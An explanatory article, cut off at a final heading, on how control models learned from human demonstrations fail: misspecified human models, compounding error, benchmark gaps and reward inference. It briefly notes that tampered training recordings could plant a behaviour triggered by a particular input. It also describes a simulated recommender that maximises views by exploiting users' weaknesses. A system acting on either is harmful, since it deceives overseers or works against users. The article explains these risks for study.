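# How control models learned from human behaviour fail, and how the failures are found and limited

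## What is a control model learned from human behaviour?

A control model is a function that takes in what a machine observes and returns the machine's next action. Roboticists usually call it a policy. In a car, the observation might be six camera images, the current speed and an instruction to turn left. The action might be a steering angle and an amount of throttle. In a robot arm, the action is typically a small movement of the gripper. Engineers can write such a function by hand or fit it to records of people doing the task.

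A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and the actions a person took. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes teleoperation as perhaps the most direct way to collect one. A person steers the robot with a joystick or keyboard while a recorder stores each observation with the command the person gave. Driving needs no special arrangement, because a car with cameras can log its driver's actions.

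Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains the control model to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. This makes control the same kind of problem as labelling photographs, except that the model predicts an action, such as a driver's steering angle, instead of a label. Lyu, Liu and colleagues observe in *LDA-1B* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) that recent large general-purpose robot models still rely mostly on behaviour cloning.

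A prediction model learns from similar records but forecasts what a person will do. Its output goes to a planner, not to the motors, but a wrong forecast can still lead to a wrong action. For example, a car may drive on because the model wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb.

### The training objective

Suppose a log holds $M$ pairs, each an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took. The model, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, gives a probability to every possible action, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Behaviour cloning looks for the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible on average:

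$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Santana starts from the probability that the model would produce all the recorded actions, which is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm is a convenience that turns the product into a sum without changing where the maximum is. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pairs are independent, although successive frames of one drive are not, and Santana acknowledges that this ignores how each action depends on the one before.

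In one frame of a driving log, for example, the car is approaching a junction at 30 km/h, the route instruction is "left", and the driver is steering 12 degrees to the left. The model outputs a bell curve over steering angles, which at this point in training is centred on 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. Under that curve, the log-probability (strictly, the log-density) of the recorded angle is about −2.81. The training program calculates how this number would change with each parameter and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises it. If the adjustment moves the centre of the curve to 9 degrees, the log-density rises to about −2.59. When the width of the curve is fixed, the log-density depends only on the squared gap between the centre and 12 degrees, which is why many papers describe behaviour cloning as minimising squared error. The program repeats this for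 the other frames in the log, usually in small batches and many times over.

The calculation does not include the driver's reason for choosing 12 degrees. The update is the same whether she was swinging wide of a cyclist, cutting the corner out of habit, or correcting an earlier mistake.

A single bell curve also fits poorly when people choose between distinct options. If half the drivers in a log pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the best-fitting curve is centred on driving straight at the van. Newer models avoid this by using more flexible distributions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the July 2026 report on a robot model from the electronics company Xiaomi, states the log-probability objective above for a whole chunk of upcoming actions at once. The network starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk of actions in five steps, a technique called flow matching, so it can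 produce one option or the other instead of their average. Training uses a flow-matching loss as a substitute for the log-probability.

### Written rules and fitted functions

An engineer might write a rule that a car must brake if the gap to the car ahead would close within two seconds. A requirements document often gives the reason for the threshold. A reviewer can read the rule and work out what the car will do in a case that nobody has tried.

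A fitted model comes with a training set, an objective and a long list of numbers, its parameters. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, put most recent robot models of this type at three to seven billion parameters. Even if the developers fully document the data and the training procedure, nobody could tell from those documents what the machine will do when the gap is two seconds, or why. If the drivers in the log tended to brake at two seconds, the model probably does too. But that tendency is encoded somewhere in the parameters, and it may change with rain, the time of day or the look of the car ahead.

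The field moved towards learned controllers because hand-written ones have problems of their own. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional driving system as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Each module has a clear objective and its failures are fairly easy to interpret, but the connections between modules are brittle. A perception module may score well on its own metric and still discard information the planner needed. Training the whole system together removes that problem but makes faults harder to trace, because it may be unclear which part of the model caused a failure. Many current driving models keep some interpretable structure, such as a map of lanes or occupied space, so the two approaches differ in degree.

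### The main families in 2026

This line of models began with ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989 and that mapped road images to steering commands. In 2016, NVIDIA's PilotNet did the same on real roads, using a much larger network and recordings of human drivers. A camera image alone doesn't show whether the driver intends to go straight or turn, so conditional imitation learning (2018) added the navigation command as an input. Driving models then began to produce whole planned paths instead of steering angles, and UniAD (2023) trained detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting together to support planning. Models for robot arms came later but developed quickly. Google's RT-1 appeared in December 2022, and its successor, RT-2, introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in 2023. By 2025, the approach was also used for driving, in models such as SimLingo,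 which aligns driving actions with language.

End-to-end driving models take in camera images, sometimes laser scans, the car's speed and a route. Most now return a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. They learn from driving logs. nuPlan, one of the main public collections, holds close to 1,300 hours of human driving from four cities. Car companies have far more data but publish little about it, and Guan and colleagues left out of their survey purely proprietary systems that lacked enough technical detail to compare. Some research models copy a program instead of people. This is often the case in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, where the program sometimes reads the true state of the simulated world directly. A model that has only cameras may then have to imitate decisions based on information it cannot observe.

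A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Its developers start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on demonstrations. A world-action model is similar but starts from a network that predicts how a scene will change, according to the glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*.

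VLA training datasets have grown quickly. RT-1 learned from about 130,000 episodes on 13 robots of a single type. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known shared collection, pools more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot and 21 institutions. Kadam and Parsa describe it as a common starting corpus for academic VLAs, while most industrial models train mainly on their makers' own data. OpenVLA, an open academic model, used 970,000 episodes from it, and the company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on roughly 10,000 hours of data. Open X-Embodiment is less varied than its size suggests. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that it consists of many smaller datasets that separate groups collected in separate rooms, with little overlap between them and little variety within each.

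Teleoperation is slow and ties up a robot, so in 2026 the largest collections record people without one:

- For the pretraining of Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), people with handheld grippers recorded 100,000 hours across more than 1,700 scenarios. The team then added over 7,200 hours of real-robot data from homes, along with other robot recordings.
- The start-up Generalist trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, on half a million hours from devices that people wore while working. The base model used no robot data, and about one hour of it was enough to adapt the model to each of the tasks in its demonstrations.
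- Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person human video.
- *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, a note by O'Shei (2026), covers the November release of a tenth of the company's million-hour corpus, with head and hand tracking.
- *Egocentric-100K*, a downloadable dataset, contains 100,405 hours of manual work by 14,228 workers.

An hour of such video is not equivalent to an hour of teleoperation, because the camera records a human hand, while the robot has a gripper with different joints and limits. Someone has to choose how to translate the hand's movements into the gripper's, and, as O'Shei notes, the video doesn't record forces or touch. Training data totals are also hard to compare across models. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers report their training data in incompatible units or not at all.

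Prediction models forecast how other road users will move. They take the recent tracks of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, usually with a map, and return several possible future paths with a probability for each. The training objective has the same form as before, but the path the person went on to take replaces the action. No operator has to label anything, because the next few seconds of the recording show that path. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard source, has more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds, about 570 hours in all.

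Models of human choice are the oldest family and come from economics and psychology. They give each option a value and turn the values into probabilities of choosing it. A robot can also use such a model in reverse, inferring a person's goal from their actions. The data are recorded decisions, often from laboratory experiments with gambles or simple games. Psych-101, a 2025 collection, contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. That is many participants for this field, but most of them were doing keypress tasks rather than driving.

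### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the model on a recording and compares its action at each moment with what the person did. The model's actions don't affect what it observes next, because every observation comes from the recording. A common score is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they penalize safe paths that differ from the driver's.

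In a closed-loop test, the model's actions take effect and change what it observes next. This also happens in real use. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI* that a robot's actions continually change its surroundings and its later observations. Closed-loop tests need a simulator or a real machine, and their results depend on its quality.

The test beds that recur in the literature differ mainly on this point:

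- LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with demonstrations that pair camera images and written instructions with movements of the arm. It runs in closed loop.
- NAVSIM scores a four-second driving plan made from one frame of a real log, checking it for safety, progress and comfort while the surrounding traffic keeps to the recording. It lies between the two kinds of test but is much closer to open loop, because the model never has to continue from where its own plan led.
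- nuPlan, built on the driving logs of the same name, offers both open-loop and closed-loop modes.
- HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey are photorealistic closed-loop simulators. They reconstruct streets from real recordings and render new camera images from wherever the model has driven, for 20 to 100 seconds at a time.

A driving model's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six leading driving models on turns alone. Four of the six had NAVSIM scores, and on NAVSIM their plans for turns succeeded in 86 to 95% of cases under a strict rule. In the three photorealistic simulators, the six models completed 36% of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100% of the same turns, so the turns were not unreasonable. Closed-loop scores can also differ widely between simulators, so a result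 from only one can mislead. One model, WA-JEPA, passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim.

### Three kinds of failure

Some failures come from unstated assumptions. Santana points out that behaviour cloning assumes, by construction, that the demonstrator acts optimally. The steering example also assumes that the model's input includes whatever the driver was reacting to. Prediction models rely on similar assumptions, so a model fitted to how people behave around human drivers may be wrong about how they treat a robot car. A mismatch between how a model assumes people behave and how they actually behave is called misspecification.

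Other failures surprise the developers because the model's behaviour is hard to predict. There are no rules to read, so they depend on tests, which can't cover every situation. Once the model acts for itself, small mistakes can lead it into less familiar situations, where they grow. It may also have learned to act on a cue that merely accompanied the right action in the recordings, and nobody will notice until the cue and the right action no longer occur together.

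Manipulation through data is possible because the recordings take the place of a written specification. Anyone who can alter them may be able to change what the machine does, or even plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. The new collections are so large that tampering is hard to catch. SmolVLA, a small open model, learned from 23,000 episodes uploaded by a community of contributors. Watching all of *Egocentric-100K* without a break would take more than eleven years.

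## What does such a model assume about people without saying so?

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded action as the right response to the recorded observation. That assumption depends on conditions that papers and specifications seldom state. One is that the machine will meet situations like those in training, which matters mainly because small copying errors grow. The rest concern what the human demonstrators could see, which options they considered, how well and how lawfully they acted, and how other people will behave once a machine is driving.

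### What people saw and which options they considered

Suppose a driver hears a siren and pulls over. The log holds camera images, speed and steering but no sound, so it shows someone pulling over on an apparently empty road. If $u$ stands for whatever the driver knew and the recorder missed, the best the model can learn is an average over it:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o) \approx \sum_u P(u \mid o)\, \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid o, u)$$

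Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings without sound. If a siren was audible in one of every 200 similar-looking frames, and drivers pulled over every time, the model will give pulling over a probability of about 0.5% in all 200. A model that samples its actions will then occasionally pull over for no reason, while one that always takes the most probable action will never pull over for an ambulance that isn't visible in the frame. Training on more silent recordings won't fix either problem.

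A designer can also assume that people saw more options than they did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only one of two packets of peanuts, the expensive one with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that knows about both packets assumes she does too, and wrongly infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is mistaken about her "choice set", the options she was actually choosing from.

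The same mistake appeared in tests in small simulated grid worlds, where a robot had to work out from a demonstration how much a person minded crossing lava. In one test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she could also have chosen a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It therefore treated her long route through lava as a deliberate choice, and its estimate of what she wanted was badly wrong.

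In randomised tests the median loss was zero, because the error often left the robot's best plan unchanged. The damage came from rare cases in which only the robot believed the best option was available, and the person also had options missing from the robot's list. Some of these losses were ten times the worst in the neighbouring categories. In the extreme case, the person chooses the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

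### Whether people acted well, lawfully and towards one goal

A driving log may mix data from a commuter who is late for work, a learner, and a courier looking for a house number. The training objective does not distinguish between them. If enough of the slow driving on residential streets came from couriers, the model may drive slowly there even when it has nothing to deliver.

The model may also learn people's attitude to the law. If most drivers pass a 50 km/h sign at 55, a model that matches them well will also drive at 55. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners obey traffic signs at all. It uses 34 kinds of sign, placed on fragments of real Moscow street maps, with an automatic checker for each rule. Many of its 5,800 closed-loop test scenes give the planner an incentive to break the rule. On the routing maps, for instance, the shortest way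 to the destination is prohibited and a longer way is legal. A run succeeds only if the planner obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

Planners without explicit access to the rules succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0% of runs. These low success rates did not show up in ordinary measures. For example, a planner called CaRL reached its destination in 73.7% of runs but had the lowest success rate, 2.9%.

These low scores are mostly another case of missing information, so they are weaker evidence about learning from driving data than they seem. Only one of the standard planners, PlanT-2, learned by imitation. It scored 5.9% without the inputs that identify the signs, which the team added only later, when they trained it further. Hand-written planners and planners trained by trial and error also did badly.

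The team used hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to force eight planners to obey the signs. They kept the best successful runs and trained PlanT-2 further to imitate 29,462 of them. Its success rate rose to 72.3%, and in most of the remaining failures it obeyed the sign but never arrived. To check that it was using the signs, the team replayed 580 scenes with the signs left standing but their identity removed. Success fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and obedience from 90.3% to 28.9%. Obedience stayed at 100% only at one type of pedestrian crossing, because the road markings and the pedestrians were still visible.

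So imitation can teach the rules if the model can tell which sign it is facing and the demonstrators reliably obey it, but ordinary driving logs don't guarantee either condition. The benchmark is also easier than a real road because the planner is given each sign's identity instead of having to read the sign, and most scenes test one rule at a time. Some of the missing knowledge may come from text. In *DriveQA* (2025), models trained on questions about traffic rules and signs became better at planning paths on recordings of real driving.

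### How people react to the machine

In the recordings that train a prediction model, nearby drivers were responding to a human. In use, they respond to whatever the machine does, so a forecast from their past movements alone is not enough. The planner needs the probability of their movements given its own plan:

$$P(\text{their path} \mid \text{history}) \quad\text{versus}\quad P(\text{their path} \mid \text{history, own plan})$$

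On a busy slip road, the forecast on the left may show every car in the next lane holding its speed. The planner then finds no gap and waits at the end of the lane, although several drivers would have let the car in if it had started to merge. A model can also wrongly assume that drivers will give way. Drivers in the log may have given way to a car that edged forward because they expected its driver to insist. They may stop doing so if they discover that a robot car always backs down. A test such as NAVSIM cannot expose either mistake because its traffic follows the recording whatever the car does.

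### Inferring what people want

Some controllers try to infer what a person wants and then pursue it by their own means. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain the person's recorded behaviour. A robot with the right reward function could act sensibly in places where nobody had demonstrated the task, or do the task better than the demonstrator. But inferring rewards from actions requires an explicit assumption about how people act on what they want.

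The standard assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people usually choose the better option, and their mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows. In situation $s$, the probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the person can expect after taking action $a$. The number $\beta$ describes how consistent the person is. Choices are completely random when $\beta$ is zero and approach perfect rationality as $\beta$ grows (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*).

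Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\bigl(Q(a) - Q(b)\bigr)$$

Suppose a driver takes the motorway three days out of four and the coast road on the fourth. The ratio is 3 to 1, and $\ln 3$ is about 1.10. If $\beta$ is 1, the motorway is worth 1.10 more to her than the coast road. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it is worth 2.20 more. We can't tell from her choices which is right, because they depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value.

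This error is fairly harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a wrong $\beta$ leaves the ranking of possible behaviours intact, since it scales every value difference by the same factor. The error causes trouble when a designer adds the inferred values to something measured on another scale, such as a fixed penalty for arriving late.

Errors that always point the same way are worse than random ones. Suppose a shopper buys the flashy packet every week because she never notices the cheaper one. The formula assumes she is choosing noisily between the two, so it fits her purchases better the larger the difference in value it assigns them, without limit. Each further purchase makes the robot more confident of a preference she may not have.

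Researchers have tried to loosen the assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets $\beta$ vary, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. It studies people comparing the outputs of language models, but the method could in principle extend to demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers demonstrators who are still learning what is good for them. It allows the person's estimate of the reward to be wrong at first, but requires the total error to grow more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

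### How much a wrong model of people matters

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly right one gives nearly right answers. Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation, because with real people an experimenter doesn't know the true reward to compare against. They built simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A robot that treated these people as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions about the reward than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, than when it assumed noise.

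They also found that a biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the robot knows about the bias. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals her preference.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the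 probabilities of actions only in very narrow bands around the exact actions in the dataset. These changes barely affect the person's overall behaviour, but they greatly affect the inferred reward because it is based only on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to be biased at precisely the points that happened to be recorded.

Their second theorem rules such constructions out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla attractive again. Under that condition, with $\theta^*$ the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones,

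$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\bigr)\right]$$

The right-hand side measures how far the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper limit on the squared reward error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

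Their experiments were encouraging. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the human model was only slightly wrong, both in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. In the grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearby point worth 1. Short-sighted people tended to stop early. A robot that assumes people are far-sighted can mistake this for a sign that they place little value on the goal.

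Ten people then played a version of the game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The team trained a model on their play by behaviour cloning and used it as the "true" human. The reward error shrank as they moved the robot's assumed model from a near-perfect player towards this one. This is encouraging, but the test was an easy one because each step mixed in more of the correct model, which a researcher trying to improve a model of real people doesn't have.

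Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. By that measure, multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original, even though it still favours exactly the same behaviour. The measure also places two tiny reward functions with opposite signs close together, although they favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate used a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all behaviours identically, and their results are much bleaker. However slightly the robot misjudges how steeply a person discounts the future, or how the person's actions affect the world, there are reward functions for which the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

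With discounting, this happens because some rewards cancel out over time. If a person gains a bonus on entering a place and loses an amount on leaving that equals the bonus after discounting, the two never affect what she does. At a slightly different discount rate they no longer cancel, and since the bonus can be any size, the difference can outweigh all her other rewards.

Hong and colleagues had found the reverse for discounting, where the error in the human model grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. The two results are compatible because they consider different sets of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and in each of their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and they accept that narrowing the candidates might avoid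 some of their negative results. A robot that only needs to learn which of a few shelves a person prefers can probably tolerate a much rougher model of her than one that has to learn her priorities from scratch.

### Preferences or irrationality?

A more basic objection is that behaviour alone can't show which parts of it were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function $R$ plus a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

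A driver who always brakes for pedestrians may want to spare them and be good at it. She may instead want to hit them but always choose the worst way to do it, or she may want nothing and brake by reflex. All three explanations predict the same braking on every road, so watching her for longer doesn't show which is right.

The paper's main contribution is an argument that preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. A sensible account of a person must describe her wants and her biases separately. The reflex account describes only what she does, so it is at least as short. The account with the murderous driver is the sensible one with two signs reversed, so it is about the same length. The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring length, and Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as semi-formal.

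People can read one another's motives, and their readings often largely agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others want, which a machine would need to have built in. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example that most people would find too obvious to state: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and isn't enjoying it.

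Gorman and Armstrong also simulated what happens when a system makes no distinction between wants and weaknesses. Their video recommender chose from 1,000 clips a day. Users were more likely to finish a clip if it matched their tastes, and equally if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched their weaknesses. When the system had data on both tastes and weaknesses and was designed only to maximise completed views, users finished about 77% of clips and were worse off than if they had done something else. When it chose the clips they would most enjoy, they finished 46% and were better off. These figures follow from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it in real users.

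Behaviour cloning sidesteps the problem, at the price of copying the mistakes along with everything else.

### Centaur, a model that only predicts

A model can also predict behaviour without any account of motives. The most ambitious attempt so far is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), which predicts a participant's next choice in a laboratory experiment. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, and trained a small set of extra parameters on the 160 experiments in Psych-101. They had rewritten each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then a line for each trial, giving details such as which key the participant pressed and how many points it earned.

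The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Even a critical commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Centaur also worked for participants and tasks that were not in its training data.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) dispute what this success means, arguing in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a "model of behavior sans cognition". They point out that a theory of memory rules out certain results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could fit data like that as readily as any other regular pattern, so its good fit to human data is weak evidence of how people think. They raise a second problem, which also applies to control models. Many participants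 saw pictures and worked against the clock, whereas Centaur received a written description. Nobody had tested whether people would behave the same way when given the text version.

Other critics tested Centaur outside its usual range. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people typically manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. A car using a driver model with that flaw would predict that other drivers brake almost instantly.

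Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, focused on the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards. They gave other language models a description of the task but did not train them on it. Some matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, which weakens the case that Centaur's special training captured something particular about human thought.

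In an earlier study, people who watched simple games learned to predict human players but struggled when an equation generated the moves. Centaur showed the same pattern, and when the paper came out, Marcel Binz, who led the project, told The New York Times (2025) that this was evidence the model had picked up something important about human cognition. But a model trained only on human choices might well do better on human players however it worked internally. Orr and colleagues note that the team's 2024 preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, while the published paper makes no such strong claim.

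In the most informative test, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best. One version deleted the instructions, another replaced them with an order to answer J every time, and a third removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses remained. It did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it was making some use of the context.

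Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions, but the false instruction is weak evidence for this. Centaur's task is to predict what a participant will do, and a transcript in which the participant keeps pressing other keys is good reason to disregard an instruction to press only J. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) describes the task similarly, as finishing a story about somebody else's experiment.

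The result with the keys alone is harder to dismiss. People tend to repeat or alternate their responses, and on two tasks, predictions based on that habit were more accurate than those of models built to represent the task. A forecaster that relies on such habits, which are one kind of misleading cue, can predict recorded choices well and still go wrong when the task changes and the habits don't carry over.

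## Why do small copying errors grow?

Behaviour cloning also relies on the machine meeting situations like the recorded ones, and the machine's own mistakes can prevent that. Suppose a model has learned to keep a car in its lane from recordings of a careful driver. On a gentle bend it steers slightly too little, and the car ends up 10 centimetres to the right of where the driver would have been. She rarely drove there, so the model has fewer examples to go on. Its next steering angle is likely to be worse, and the car drifts to 25 centimetres. At 60 centimetres the wheels are on the edge line. The driver never went that far, so the recordings contain no images from that position and no examples of how to steer back. Small mistakes grow in this way because each one leads to a less familiar situation, and researchers call this compounding error.

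If a program that labels photographs gets one wrong, the mistake doesn't affect the next photograph. The usual guarantees for such programs assume that the examples met in use are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails for a cloned controller, because its actions influence its later inputs. The model is trained on situations the human driver got into, but in use it faces situations that result from its own driving. This distribution shift can occur even if the road, weather and traffic are exactly as they were in the recordings.

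### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (complete failure). A mistake is any action that differs from the demonstrator's. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the model makes a mistake at step $t$ in the situations the demonstrator met, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

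Until its first mistake, the model is exactly where the demonstrator would have been, so these probabilities still apply. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the model never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 on that step and on every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

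With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$, the equivalent of ten completely failed steps per run. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be $\varepsilon T = 0.1$. At ten actions a second, this task lasts ten seconds. Doubling its length would raise the first bound to 40 and the second to 0.2.

The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the mistakes fall on the first step. The model then makes a mistake there in one run out of ten, and each of those runs loses all 100 steps. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, the extra cost is 5.05.

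Errors can add up to a total this large. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it receives the correct previous item as input, but in use it receives its own previous answer. If there are only two possible answers, one error can make every later answer wrong until another error flips them back. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, the paper's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers per run.

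In many tasks, mistakes do less harm because they can be corrected. For example, a driver who is 10 centimetres too far right can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if the demonstrator could correct any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, the total extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$. But here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into, which recordings of good driving may not cover. In their training method, DAgger, the demonstrator shows what to do in those situations.

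### How longer recordings help

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given, but in practice that rate depends on the training data, and longer recordings contain more data. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many recorded runs a model needs as tasks get longer. In older analyses, this number grew as $T^2$ when every step could earn a reward.

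One analysis of the log-probability objective that behaviour cloning normally uses is based on the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, this chance is the same whether the model is driving or only proposing actions while the demonstrator drives, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A model that disagrees with the demonstrator at any point in only a few recorded runs will therefore rarely go astray when it drives.

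With $n$ recorded runs and a set of $|\Pi|$ candidate models to choose from, they proved that, except with probability $\delta$,

$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. If a robot earns a single reward of 1 for finishing, the bound on the loss doesn't depend on the length of the task. For example, with a million candidate models, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the model loses at most 0.14 of that reward, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the robot can earn up to 1 on every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$.

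Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for any given $\varepsilon$, but longer recordings can reduce $\varepsilon$, the error per step, enough to cancel one factor of $T$.

The quadratic term returns if each time step has its own model, though hardly anyone builds controllers that way. It can also return if the demonstrator's choices are partly random, and in the worst case even asking the demonstrator for help during training doesn't remove it. The formula requires one of the candidate models to match the demonstrator exactly. Human recordings often break these conditions. If drivers pass a parked van on either side, their choice can look random given the model's inputs, and a model without audio input can't match a driver who pulled over for a siren.

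Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which they cloned a simulated two-legged walker and a player of the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled so that longer runs could not earn more in total. The gap between the clone and the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the run. However, each demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as its clone, so an exact copy was possible. The gap did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences seemed to need a more complex network.

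### When actions are continuous

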